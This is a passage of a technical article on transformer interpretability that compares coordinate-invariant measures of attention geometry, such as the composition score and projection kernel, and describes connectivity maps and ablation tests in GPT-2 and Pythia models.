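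Many newer models allow less freedom in choosing Λ because they use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which pair up the coordinates of each query and key and rotate each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. Λ has to be compatible with these rotations, but Yao and colleagues show that it can still rotate and rescale each pair separately. Stretching one pair more than another changes the cosines, so they still depend on the choice of Λ.

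This has practical consequences for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity with other keys. Two sets of weights that compute the same function could lead it to discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works well, only that key geometry can explain why. They suggest measuring the difference between two keys as

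d² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂)

where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries that actually occur. This is the mean squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. When Λ changes the keys, it changes Ω to compensate, so d stays the same.

Subspaces of the residual stream avoid this problem. Multiplying W_Q by Λ recombines its rows, but the rows still span the same subspace of the stream. Comparisons between heads should therefore use what the heads read from and write to the stream, rather than their internal queries and keys.

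### When angles in the residual stream are meaningful

In the residual stream, whether angles between feature directions are meaningful depends on normalisation. Without it, the previous section's rotation argument would work for any invertible matrix A, replacing every writer's W_out with A W_out and every reader's W_in with W_in A⁻¹. Angles would then be as arbitrary as they are between keys. A would only have to be the same at every layer, because each layer adds its output to the existing stream.

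RMSNorm, once its gains γ have been absorbed into the next weights, replaces a stream vector x of dimension d with √d x/|x|, where |x| is the length of x. After the change of coordinates A, a reader receives √d W_in x/|Ax| instead of √d W_in x/|x|. These are equal for every x only if A preserves lengths, meaning that A is a rotation or a reflection. Scaling the whole stream by a constant is also harmless, because the normalisation cancels it (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Rotations, reflections and scaling all preserve angles and ratios of lengths, but scaling changes the lengths themselves.

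LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which removes any component along (1, 1, …, 1). We can therefore add any multiple of that vector to any write vector without affecting the output. In four dimensions, for example, (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) are perpendicular, but adding (1, 1, 1, 1) to both gives (2, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2, 0), whose cosine is 0.67. In GPT-2, angles between write vectors or between readouts are meaningful only after we subtract the mean from each vector. We also need to absorb the gains into the input weights first, because doubling a gain and halving the matching input weights leaves the model unchanged.

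With those corrections, angles in the residual stream are properties of the model, but they may not matter much. A writer's effect on a reader depends on the dot product r · w, which every invertible A preserves, so the virtual weights of the first section are the same in any coordinates. The angle between two write vectors affects the output only through the length of their sum, and hence through σ. The architectural case for angles therefore depends on LayerNorm's division by σ, which Heimersheim and Baroni et al. removed from versions of GPT-2 with barely any rise in loss. Any invertible A is allowed again in those models.

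### An audit of common measurements

Yao and colleagues sort the quantities that researchers often report by the largest set of coordinate changes under which each stays the same. Some of their entries are:

| Coordinates may change by | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | The number of dimensions that activations span; whether one subspace contains another; the dimension of their intersection |
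| Rotation, uniform scaling and a shift | All of the above, plus cosines, principal angles between subspaces, nearest neighbours, and the directions along which activations vary most |
| Rotation and a shift | All of the above, plus lengths, distances, the size of an intervention, and a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error |

By the calculation above, the middle row applies to the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, except that shifts are not allowed. So a steering vector "of length 8" is not well defined unless we also know the typical length of the stream vectors.

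A study with several steps is generally only as robust as the step that requires the strongest assumptions. Yao and colleagues discuss work by Arditi and others on how chat models refuse harmful requests. Arditi's team computed one difference between average activations and used it in two experiments. They added the vector at its full length in one, and removed the activation's component along its direction in the other, where the vector's length doesn't matter. Both experiments worked, and the team took them as evidence for a single refusal direction. The difference between these uses seems minor here, since both concern the same line. It is more serious when researchers steer a model with a probe's weights, because they are treating a vector that reads from activations as one that the model writes to them.

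One objection is that training gives us a particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the model we have. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that such a fact concerns the weights and the training procedure together, and that researchers should show it holds across random seeds and training runs before generalising from it. This demand is reasonable, and the outlier coordinates of the previous section show that it can be met. They fail the invariance test, because a rotation removes them, but they appear in many models, and experiments have traced them to the Adam algorithm. They are therefore a regularity of training, though not a property of the function that the model computes.

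### The causal inner product

If neither training nor architecture determines which inner product to use, we might choose one that fits the meanings of words. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) take this approach in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They specify a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. For example, gender and the choice between English and French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist.

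Their theory covers only the last step of the model, where the logit of token y is λ(x) · γ(y). Here λ(x) is the final vector for the context x, and γ(y) is the token's row of the unembedding. Replacing γ(y) by Aγ(y) and λ(x) by A⁻ᵀλ(x) leaves every logit the same, so the training objective does not single out an inner product. (The final normalisation leaves a real transformer with less freedom, so this is an argument about the objective rather than the architecture.)

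Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one that makes separable concepts perpendicular. To estimate it, they assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value for one concept tells us nothing about its value for a separable one. This narrows down the possibilities but leaves as many free numbers as the space has dimensions. The simplest choice gives

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

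where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. This is equivalent to whitening, which means stretching the space until the unembedding vectors vary equally in every direction, and then taking ordinary dot products. Because Σ changes along with the vectors, the result is the same in any coordinates. It also supplies a link between reading and writing. A concept's direction in the unembedding space works as a probe on λ(x), and multiplying it by Σ⁻¹ turns it into a steering vector.

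They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the differences within word pairs lined up with the concept's average direction far better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The French–Spanish direction separated French from Spanish passages of Wikipedia, but the gender direction did not. Adding the gender vector after "Long live the" made "queen" more likely than "king" without affecting the choice between "king" and "King". The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, as the theory predicts.

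Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that this last result would occur anyway. Whitening makes the token vectors more nearly perpendicular. If the stream had at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, whitening would make them exactly perpendicular, and any invented categories would pass the test. Real models have fewer dimensions, but random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are already nearly perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues reran the code from a follow-up study by Park's group on hierarchies such as animals and mammals. They got similar results for joy and sadness, which should point in opposite directions, for categories of random words such as "toaster" and "penguin", and for an untrained unembedding matrix.

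This objection seems to rule out near-perpendicularity as evidence. It does not affect the alignment within word pairs, which Park and colleagues compared with random pairs, or the test on Wikipedia passages. The steering test, however, adds little independent evidence. Adding a vector u at the last step changes each token's logit by exactly u · γ(y), so the test largely repeats their earlier measurements of inner products.

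Later results give little sign that whitening reveals how models organise concepts. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds hierarchical structure in Gemma 2B's unembedding with and without whitening, so whitening can't be its only source, but argues that word co-occurrence statistics are enough to produce it. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) argues that the causal geometry, if right, should help map one language's representations onto another's. In a controlled test across 17 models and four language pairs, the directions picked out by that geometry brought no measurable improvement. The causal inner product is still a consistent way to convert probes into steering vectors at the last layer, but its theory does not extend to earlier layers.

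### How many features a linear reader can use

The distinction between writing and reading also affects how many features a model can hold. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions are needed for m features when at most k of them are active at once. If the features can be read by any method, classical results on compressed sensing imply that a constant multiple of k log(m/k) dimensions is enough. One such method finds the list of feature strengths with the smallest total absolute value among all those that could have produced the activation. A component that takes a dot product can't carry out that search.

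For linear readers, they prove that a multiple of k² log m dimensions is enough to keep every reading within an error ε when k of the m features are active. The proof uses random write vectors and reads each feature with its own write vector. If every pair of vectors overlaps by less than ε/k, the k active features together cause an error below ε. Random vectors achieve this once the number of dimensions reaches about 4k² ln m/ε². For a million features, ten of them active, and ε = 0.5, that is about 22,000 dimensions. Squaring the number of features to a trillion only doubles this figure, but doubling the number of active features quadruples it.

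They also prove that linear readers need at least a constant multiple of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, so no other arrangement does much better. The table of dot products between all readouts and all write vectors has rank at most d, but a table with values near 1 on the diagonal and small values elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, every large group of features contains a pair that interfere, and a theorem about graphs then implies that some readout receives interference from at least 2k features. At least k of these shift the readout in the same direction, and an input that activates them together causes too large an error. Giving the reader a bias and a nonlinear activation function, as in an MLP neuron, does not help much.

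These bounds support the idea that a model can store far more features than it has dimensions and still read them linearly. They also suggest that the main limit is on how many features can be active at once. But they guarantee accuracy even on the worst possible input, where all the errors add up. On typical inputs the errors partly cancel, as in the first section's estimate for random directions in GPT-2 small. If occasional mistakes are acceptable, a model could therefore have many more features active at once than the quadratic bound suggests.

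### Whether the architecture forces linearity

All of this assumes that features are linear, and researchers disagree about why they would be. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes linearity to training, through the combination of the next-token objective and gradient descent's bias towards certain solutions. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture requires it, because heads copy information through a linear OV matrix and the unembedding is also linear. They prove that any feature a model decodes through such a linear map must occupy the same subspace in every context.

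The proof supposes that a fixed vector w recovers the feature as w · h. The part of h perpendicular to w doesn't affect w · h, so the relevant information lies along w in every context. This is correct, but it assumes that a linear readout exists, which is most of what the theorem was supposed to explain. The theorem also determines only the readout direction, which can differ from the direction the model writes along. In the example with (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the model writes the feature along (1, 0), but the readout uses the component along (1, −0.75).

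Saurez and colleagues also claim that a token's own representation points along its feature's direction, so the vector for "France" would locate the concept in "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, they compared the vectors for class names with the average vectors for indirect descriptions, one attention head at a time. In between 86 and 98 percent of heads, depending on the dataset, the average cosine was higher when the name and descriptions matched than when they belonged to different classes. This result is useful for finding directions without labelled data, but it is much weaker than the proportionality their theorem states.

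Their best evidence comes from a small experiment in which they trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear unembedding with an MLP. The model reached about 95 percent accuracy on held-out problems, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 percent. With some other random seeds, the model did develop a regular structure and the probe succeeded. So a nonlinear reader allows a model to store information in a form that linear probes miss. Ordinary transformers have nonlinear readers in every layer, because each layer contains an MLP whose neurons can jointly compute a function that no single readout could. The architectural argument is therefore strongest for what attention heads copy and what the unembedding reads, and weaker for information that only MLPs use.

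## Measuring how far one component reads what another writes

The virtual weight between two neurons is a single number, but between two attention heads it is a 768 by 768 matrix. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one comes from an earlier layer than the other, and each pair has three such matrices. To compare the pairs, researchers have to reduce each matrix to one number. The composition score and the projection kernel both do this, but only the composition score depends on how strongly each head amplifies each direction. The two measures rank most pairs similarly, but they often differ in which pairs they rank highest, and those are the pairs researchers most want to find.

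### How a writer enters an attention score

Take one head as the writer and a head in a later layer as the reader. At each position i, the stream vector splits into the writer's contribution and everything else:

x(i) = x̄(i) + W_OV u(i)

Here W_OV is the writer's OV matrix, and u(i) is the average of the stream vectors it attended to, weighted by its attention. If W′_QK is the reader's QK matrix, the reader's attention score between positions i and j is x(i)ᵀ W′_QK x(j), up to a fixed scaling. Wang multiplies this out into four terms:

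x̄(i)ᵀ W′_QK x̄(j)
+ x̄(i)ᵀ W′_QK W_OV u(j)
+ (W_OV u(i))ᵀ W′_QK x̄(j)
+ (W_OV u(i))ᵀ W′_QK W_OV u(j)

The first term does not involve the writer. In the second term, the writer contributes to the key at position j, and its effect depends on the product W′_QK W_OV. This is K-composition, which the induction circuit uses. In the third term, the writer contributes to the query at position i, and its effect depends on W′_QKᵀ W_OV, with a transpose because the writer's output multiplies W′_QK from the left. This is Q-composition, which the S-inhibition heads use to redirect the name-mover heads.

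In the last term, the writer contributes to both the query and the key. Wang argues that this term doesn't need a separate score, because dividing its product of matrices by their norms gives a number that can't exceed either the K-composition or the Q-composition score. If the writer can't affect the reader's keys, or can't affect its queries, the term is zero. In GPT-2 small, the number is never more than 0.35 times the smaller of those two scores. But these scores depend only on the weights, and the term grows with the square of the writer's output, so it could still matter on a text where the writer is very active at both positions.

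V-composition changes what the reader copies rather than where it attends. From position j the reader copies W′_OV x(j), which includes W′_OV W_OV u(j). Since u(j) is an average over earlier positions, the two heads together can carry information from a position the writer attended to, through position j, to position i.

### The composition score

Each of these products has the form RW, where W is the writer's OV matrix. The reader's matrix R is W′_QK for K-composition, W′_QKᵀ for Q-composition and W′_OV for V-composition. Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score to measure the size of the product relative to its factors:

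C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Wang extends the score to neurons and to the embedding and unembedding matrices, and calls it the coupling coefficient. For two neurons, it is the absolute value of the cosine between the writer's write direction and the reader's read direction.

The squared Frobenius norm ‖M‖² is also the average squared length of Mx when x is random and varies equally in every direction, as Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) point out in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. So ‖RW‖ measures how strongly the reader responds to the writer when the writer's inputs vary this way, but real stream vectors vary far more in some directions than in others.

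To see what C depends on, we can write both matrices as sums of the simple operations described in the first section. Let the reader have input directions v₁, v₂, …, singular values σ₁, σ₂, … and output directions y₁, y₂, …. Let the writer have input directions z₁, z₂, …, singular values s₁, s₂, … and output directions a₁, a₂, …. Multiplying the two sums gives

RW = Σ σ_k s_l (v_k · a_l) y_k z_lᵀ

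where the sum runs over every combination of k and l. The matrices y_k z_lᵀ all have norm 1, and they are perpendicular to one another if we treat each as one long list of numbers. So ‖RW‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. Since ‖R‖² is the sum of the σ_k², and ‖W‖² the sum of the s_l², dividing gives

C² = Σ p_k q_l cos²θ_kl

Here θ_kl is the angle between the reader's direction v_k and the writer's direction a_l, p_k is the reader's σ_k² divided by the sum of σ_k² over all its directions, and q_l is the corresponding share for the writer. Both sets of shares sum to 1, so C² is a weighted average of the squared cosines of these angles. It is large only if the directions the writer amplifies most are close to those the reader amplifies most.

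The formula also gives the score expected by chance. If we rotate the writer's directions at random, each squared cosine averages 1/d, as it would for any two random directions. Their weighted average therefore has the same expected value, whatever the weights. For GPT-2 small, the expected C² is 1/768, or 0.0013, for both heads and neurons.

However, the largest possible score depends on the components. C equals 1 only if the reader and the writer each use a single direction and the two directions coincide. Suppose two heads use the same 64 directions and amplify them equally. Each of the reader's directions matches one of the writer's and is perpendicular to the other 63, so C² = 64 × (1/64)² = 1/64, and C = 0.125. If both matrices were the identity, the reader would receive everything the writer wrote, but C² would be 1/d, which is the chance level.

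Wang considers this the right result, because a pair coupled equally over every direction shows no selective alignment. This makes C useful for looking for dedicated channels, but a poor measure of how much of a writer's output a reader can receive.

### Principal angles and the projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues instead measure the overlap between the writer's write subspace and the reader's read subspace. One angle isn't enough to describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other. For example, two planes in three-dimensional space always share a line, whatever angle they meet at.

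Principal angles compare two subspaces using one angle per dimension. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. We then find the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen in their own subspaces, and repeat until one subspace has no dimensions left. For two planes in three dimensions, the first principal angle is zero and the second is the angle at which the planes meet. To compute the angles, we put perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace into the columns of matrices U₁ and U₂. The singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ are the cosines of the principal angles.

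The projection kernel is the sum of the squared cosines:

PK = Σ cos²θ_i = ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²

The overlap between two m-dimensional subspaces lies between 0 and m. If the subspaces share some directions exactly and are otherwise perpendicular, the overlap equals the number of shared directions. For random subspaces of a d-dimensional residual stream, the average overlap is m²/d. For heads in GPT-2 small, this is about 5.3 out of a maximum of 64.

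The projection kernel (PK) is the sum of cos²θ_kl over all pairs of the reader's and writer's singular directions, without the weights p_k and q_l used in C². If the singular values within each matrix are all equal, PK is m² times C².

The missing weights also mean that PK depends on fewer of the heads' matrices. The K-composition product is W′_Qᵀ (W′_K W_O) W_V. PK uses only the subspaces of W′_K and W_O, whereas C also depends on the reader's query weights and the writer's value weights. One reason to include them, given by Wang, is that a key direction that matches nothing in the query weights has no effect on attention. Such a direction has a singular value near zero in W′_QK, so it has almost no effect on C but counts in full toward PK.

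### An example in ten dimensions

Suppose the stream has ten dimensions, and e₁, e₂ and e₃ are unit vectors along the first three axes. A reader amplifies e₁ by 3 and e₂ by 1. The squares are 9 and 1, so its shares are 0.9 and 0.1. A writer writes along e₁ and e₃. They share only e₁, so C² is 0.9 times the writer's share for e₁.

| Writer's singular values on e₁ and e₃ | C² | C² by chance | PK | PK by chance |
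|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 |

The first writer's composition score with the reader is no higher than a random writer's would be, and the second writer's is very high. PK is the same for both because they write to the same subspace. One principal angle between that subspace and the reader's is 0 degrees, and the other is 90.

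If both writers receive an input of strength 1 for e₁, the reader's response is 3 to the first and 9 to the second. The composition score reflects this difference, but PK cannot. But suppose that on ordinary text the first writer's inputs typically have strength 12 for e₁ and 1 for e₃. It then writes 12 along e₁ and 3 along e₃, so most of its output is along e₁, the direction to which the reader is most sensitive, although C² is still 0.09.

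### Folding normalisation into the weights

Both measures require us to choose which weights to use. Wang folds the fixed steps of LayerNorm into the reader by multiplying each input weight by the matching gain γ and then subtracting each row's mean. Wang also subtracts the mean from every write vector.

Suppose the reader in the example has raw weights that treat e₁ and e₂ equally, and that γ is 3 on the first coordinate and 1 on the others (ignoring the mean). With the second writer, the raw weights give C² = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, but the folded weights give the correct value, 0.81. PK doesn't change here because the directions lie along axes, but in general it does. For example, a reader whose raw weights point along (1, 1) in the first two coordinates reads along (3, 1) once γ is folded in, so its squared cosine with a writer along (1, 1) falls from 1 to 0.8.

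Doubling a gain and halving the matching input weights changes measurements on raw weights but not those on folded weights. Folding can't remove the division by the standard deviation. This division doesn't change the ranking of writers for a given reader, but it makes the strength of a path through several layers hard to estimate.

### Whether singular values belong in the measure

Yamagiwa and colleagues object that a few directions can dominate the composition score and hide the overlap between whole subspaces. For each of the three kinds of composition, they took the five pairs of heads in GPT-2 small with the highest composition scores and examined the 4,096 terms that add up to C². For many pairs, 10 to 100 of these terms made up most of the total. In the pairs with the highest PK, the terms of the PK sum decreased much more gradually.

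Wang treats the singular values as part of the channel because little passes along a direction in which the writer barely writes or to which the reader barely responds. This seems the better argument for estimating a writer's likely influence when nothing is known about its inputs. The objection is stronger for judging whether a connection is possible at all, because a small singular value can be misleading, as it was for the writer with strong inputs in the example.

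Two of the other objections to C are weaker. The first is that C changes if we insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between the reader and the writer, even though RW stays the same. But PK changes too, unless the matrix preserves angles, in which case neither measure changes. The second is that C is sensitive to scale. Yamagiwa and colleagues infer this from their finding that V-composition scores tend to be lower for heads with larger norms, with a rank correlation of −0.39. However, multiplying a whole matrix by a constant leaves C unchanged, so the correlation must come from some other difference between heads with large and small norms, such as which directions they use or how evenly they amplify them.

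Over all 9,504 pairs, the two measures agree well, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Q-composition, 0.84 for K-composition and 0.87 for V-composition. Among pairs in the top 3 percent by at least one measure, the correlations fall to −0.25, −0.11 and 0.19. Some of this drop is a selection effect, because selecting pairs that are high on either measure includes many that are high on only one. But many of the pairs that reached the top 3 percent only by the composition score had small PK values, so the measures do disagree about the top pairs, though probably less than these correlations suggest.

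### Which measure finds known connections

To find out which measure is more useful, Yamagiwa and colleagues first compared them on a two-layer model without MLPs. For K-composition, PK was high for only two pairs of heads, those connecting the two strongest previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score was high for one of these pairs, low for the other, and fairly high for many unrelated pairs. In GPT-2 small, the 20 highest PK scores for Q-composition included connections from an S-inhibition head to a name-mover head and to two of its backups, as expected from the indirect-object circuit.

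They also ran a larger test. They labelled 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads as belonging to known classes, mostly from the indirect-object circuit. Going down the list of pairs from the highest score, they recorded what share of the heads found so far had labels (precision) and what share of the labelled heads had turned up (recall). The area under the resulting curve is 1 for a perfect ranking. A random one would get roughly 0.25, the share of heads with labels. They repeated the test on two other small language models, and also tried a simplified composition score that uses only the two matrices that meet in the stream, such as W′_K and W_O. The averages over the three kinds of composition were:

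| Measure | GPT-2 small | BLOOM-560M | Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
| Simplified composition score | 0.303 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| Composition score | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.190 |

PK did best overall in all three models, and in GPT-2 small the ordinary composition score was barely better than chance. But for V-composition in GPT-2 small, PK scored 0.289, lower than the 0.428 scored by a standard measure of how well one matrix can be rotated onto another.

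These results support PK less strongly than they seem to. If singular values were the whole problem, the simplified score, which keeps them, should do about as badly as the ordinary one. Yet in BLOOM the simplified score accounts for about two-thirds of PK's advantage, and in Qwen for about half. Only in GPT-2 small does most of the advantage appear when the singular values go. (The simplified score is itself a doubtful guide, because it changes under the changes of coordinates inside a head that leave the model's output the same.)

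The test also counts a high score between two labelled heads as a success even if those heads never interact. A measure could do well partly by favouring late layers, since most of the name-mover heads and their backups are there, whereas the composition score's top pairs include many unlabelled heads in early layers. Yamagiwa and colleagues used raw weights for their main results, although they report that folding changes the composition score substantially.

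Wang's result with folded weights is more favourable to the composition score. Of all the heads that could affect the keys of GPT-2 small's five induction heads, the same previous-token head, head 11 in layer 4, scores highest for all five. But Wang does not test PK on the same task.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, had less success with the composition score. In GPT-2 small, pairs of heads already known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The scores became much clearer once they split each head into its single directions. Both findings can be right if the score works for some connections and not for others. No study has yet tested which of the two measures, applied to folded weights, finds more of the connections confirmed by intervention.

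### What to compare a score with

A score means little unless we know what unrelated components would get. The random-rotation null distribution supplies one answer. It keeps the singular values of both components fixed and rotates one of them at random. Its mean is 1/d, and Wang derives its variance as well:

Var(C²) = 2/((d − 1)(d + 2)) × (Σ p_k² − 1/d)(Σ q_l² − 1/d)

The sum Σ p_k² is 1 if the reader uses only one direction, and 1/64 if it uses 64 equally. Scores therefore vary much more for components that use few directions than for those that use many. In the ten-dimensional example, the standard deviation is 0.098, so a score of 0.09 is a tenth of a standard deviation below chance and a score of 0.81 is more than seven above. If all the singular values are equal, the formula gives the variance that Yamagiwa and colleagues use for PK. In GPT-2 small, PK between two random heads would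 average 5.33, with a standard deviation of 0.11.

If two neurons have random directions, we know the full distribution of the cosine between them, and even a modest cosine is very unlikely. GPT-2 small has about 623 million pairs of neurons in different layers. If their directions were random, we would expect about 14 pairs to have an absolute cosine above 0.2 and none above 0.23.

Untrained models fit the random-rotation null well. In a randomly initialised GPT-2, about 2 percent of head pairs scored more than two standard deviations above chance, and about 2 percent scored more than two below. After training, 47 percent of pairs in GPT-2 small scored at least two standard deviations above chance, so scoring above chance isn't enough to call a pair connected.

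Yamagiwa and colleagues compared PK values with the random level for every way of pairing the query, key, value and output weights of two heads. The values were far from random for the pairings through which information can pass, from one head's output to another's query, key or value. But they were furthest from random for query weights paired with query weights, and one head's query weights do not write anything that another's could read. This also suggests that heads can overlap because they rely on the same commonly used parts of the stream, without one affecting the other.

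This may also explain why whole-head scores are noisy. If two heads shared exactly one direction and were otherwise random, their expected PK would be 1 + 63²/767, or about 6.2, which is nearly eight standard deviations above chance. But trained pairs that exceed chance on the composition score typically do so by about 16 standard deviations, so a one-dimensional channel could easily go unnoticed among them.

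To pick out exceptional pairs, Wang instead uses an empirical null distribution, estimated from the trained model's own scores. The pairs are first grouped by the kind of connection and by the number of layers between writer and reader. K-composition pairs three layers apart, for example, form one group. Each pair then gets the score

z = (C − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

where the median is that of the group and MAD is the median distance from it. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the scores follow a bell curve. The ordinary mean and standard deviation would not work as well, because the strongest pairs inflate them. When Wang tried them, the estimated standard deviation rose by up to a factor of five and 61 percent of the selected head pairs were lost.

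When thousands of pairs are tested, some will score high by chance. Accepting every pair with a p-value (the probability of a score at least that high under the null) below 0.05 would give about 475 expected false positives among the 9,504 K-composition pairs. Wang uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted pairs, here to 5 percent. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of pairs tested. It then accepts the k pairs with the smallest p-values. For example, it can accept 350 of the K-composition pairs only if the 350th p-value is at most about 0.0018.

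The 5 percent guarantee depends on the accuracy of the null distribution. Wang's version assumes that real channels are rare within each group and that the remaining scores roughly follow a bell curve. The first assumption fails for the embedding, which nearly every head reads, so Wang selects no connections there. If many pairs of heads shared a weak connection, it would become part of the null and go undetected. A "false discovery" here is a pair that is no more strongly coupled than its peers. Such a pair may still communicate, and selection does not prove that a pair communicates.

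### What weights alone cannot show

Like virtual weights, these scores measure what Wang calls potential connectivity, rather than how much signal actually passes between components. The second writer in the ten-dimensional example has C² = 0.81, but it passes nothing to the reader if ordinary text never gives it the input that it converts into e₁. A third component could also cancel the signal by always writing the opposite vector.

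The connection between two attention heads also depends on the text, because attention weights do. In V-composition, the reader can receive the writer's output only from positions it attends to, so even a perfect match between the OV matrices has no effect if the reader always attends elsewhere. A score for a pair of heads also can't show at which token the connection operates. Researchers identified that token for the S-inhibition heads by patching activations.

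A low score is weak evidence that two heads are unconnected. A direction with a small singular value can carry a strong signal if its inputs are large, and the product of two heads' matrices leaves out any influence that one head has on the other through an MLP between them. Even the 30 highest PK scores for each kind of composition in GPT-2 small leave out some of the connections in the indirect-object circuit. For example, PK is small for the effect of the duplicate-token and induction heads on the keys of the S-inhibition heads.

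## What whole-model measurements show about shared subspaces

Some directions might link only two components, while others carry information that dozens of components read. Researchers have to measure the whole model to tell these apart, because a score for one pair of heads doesn't show how the rest of the model uses the same directions. Wang took such measurements mainly from weights, in a preprint of August 2026. A month earlier, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) had instead measured how activations affect the words a model later produces. Both studies found directions that many components share, but the two sets of directions were very different.

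### A map of every connection

In seven models, Wang scored every pair of components in which one could influence the other. The models were three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M and three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints from training. GPT-2 small has 633 million such pairs, nearly all of them pairs of neurons, and Pythia-6.9B has 134 billion. Wang computes each head pair's score exactly from matrix products only as wide as a head, which reduces the computation per pair by a factor of 144 in GPT-2 small. Scoring all the pairs on one consumer graphics card takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B.

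In every model, 70 to 89 percent of head pairs, averaged over the three kinds of composition, have scores at least two standard deviations above or below the score expected from random rotation. The table gives the percentage of pairs on each side.

| Model | K-composition | Q-composition | V-composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55 above, 34 below | 61 above, 27 below | 25 above, 65 below |
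| Pythia-160M, step 1,000 | 61 above, 0 below | 73 above, 0 below | 15 above, 7 below |
| Pythia-160M, step 4,000 | 48 above, 17 below | 66 above, 8 below | 22 above, 45 below |
| Pythia-160M, fully trained | 50 above, 27 below | 65 above, 16 below | 21 above, 63 below |
| Pythia-6.9B, fully trained | 84 above, 4 below | 50 above, 10 below | 31 above, 50 below |

Alignment appears within the first thousand training steps. Head pairs that overlap less than chance mostly appear later, although 7 percent of V-composition pairs in Pythia-160M are already below chance at step 1,000. In Pythia-2.8B, the share of K-composition pairs above chance falls from 79 percent at step 1,000 to 55 percent at the end of training. Training seems to align most heads with one another first and then separate some of them.

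In all seven models, more head pairs have V-composition below chance than above it. Wang calls this active suppression and leaves the reason open. The weights show only that most heads copy from directions that earlier heads write to relatively little, not that anything is suppressing a signal.

If 84 percent of the K-composition pairs in Pythia-6.9B overlap more than chance would predict, they can't all be private links. A simpler explanation is that many heads use some of the same directions. The map of GPT-2 small also shows that heads and neurons in every layer read the token embedding more than chance would predict. Only the heads of layers 1 and 2 read the position embedding more than chance would predict, and almost all other heads read it less. The heads of the first layer overlap less than chance would predict with those of the next seven layers, but they align strongly with the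 last two layers and the unembedding.

Most pairs of neurons are about as aligned as random directions would be, but a small minority are much more aligned. In GPT-2 small, 140,927 pairs have an absolute cosine above 0.2, compared with about 14 expected for random directions, and 2,066 pairs exceed 0.5. On ordinary text, the activations of those 2,066 pairs have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. The alignments are therefore unlikely to be unused leftovers of training, though correlated neurons don't necessarily affect each other.

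### A community of heads that supports copying

Wang drew a graph of GPT-2 small's heads, keeping only the connections that stood out among others of the same kind and distance, which left 1,051 of 28,512. A standard algorithm then found five communities, groups of heads with more links inside them than chance would produce. Each has 19 to 38 heads and spans at least eight of the 12 layers. The communities are only loosely separated, with a modularity of 0.28, where zero means no more links inside communities than expected by chance. But repeated runs gave similar results, and all of them put the five known induction heads and two of the three name-mover heads in the same community.

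Wang tested this community of 30 heads on sequences of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. GPT-2 small's loss is about 12.6 nats per token on the first copy and 0.2 on the second. The difference, called the induction gain, measures how much the model benefits from copying. A one-nat rise in loss means that the probability given to the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

Fixing all 30 heads at their average outputs removed 94.7 percent of this gain. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9 percent. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8 percent, so the known heads are only part of what the model uses.

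The other 25 heads provide the most convincing evidence for the map. Removing them while leaving the five induction heads in place reduced the gain by 72.9 percent. Removing only the previous-token head (layer 4, head 11) reduced it by 1.9 percent, and removing only the remaining 24 reduced it by 13.5 percent. These heads apparently compensate for one another, so a search that removed one head at a time would miss most of their importance. Wang chose this community because it contained the induction heads and did not ablate the other four, so the experiment validates this community but does not show that the others correspond to functions.

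Replication in other models was mixed. In GPT-2 medium, a community of 47 heads carried 93.4 percent of the gain, and the control sets carried 2 percent. In Pythia-2.8B the figure was 97.1 percent, but the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, which is too many to localize the gain well. Random sets drawn from outside it removed only 2.9 percent. In GPT-Neo, random sets of the same size removed 63.5 percent of the gain, and Wang treats that model as a caveat rather than as evidence.

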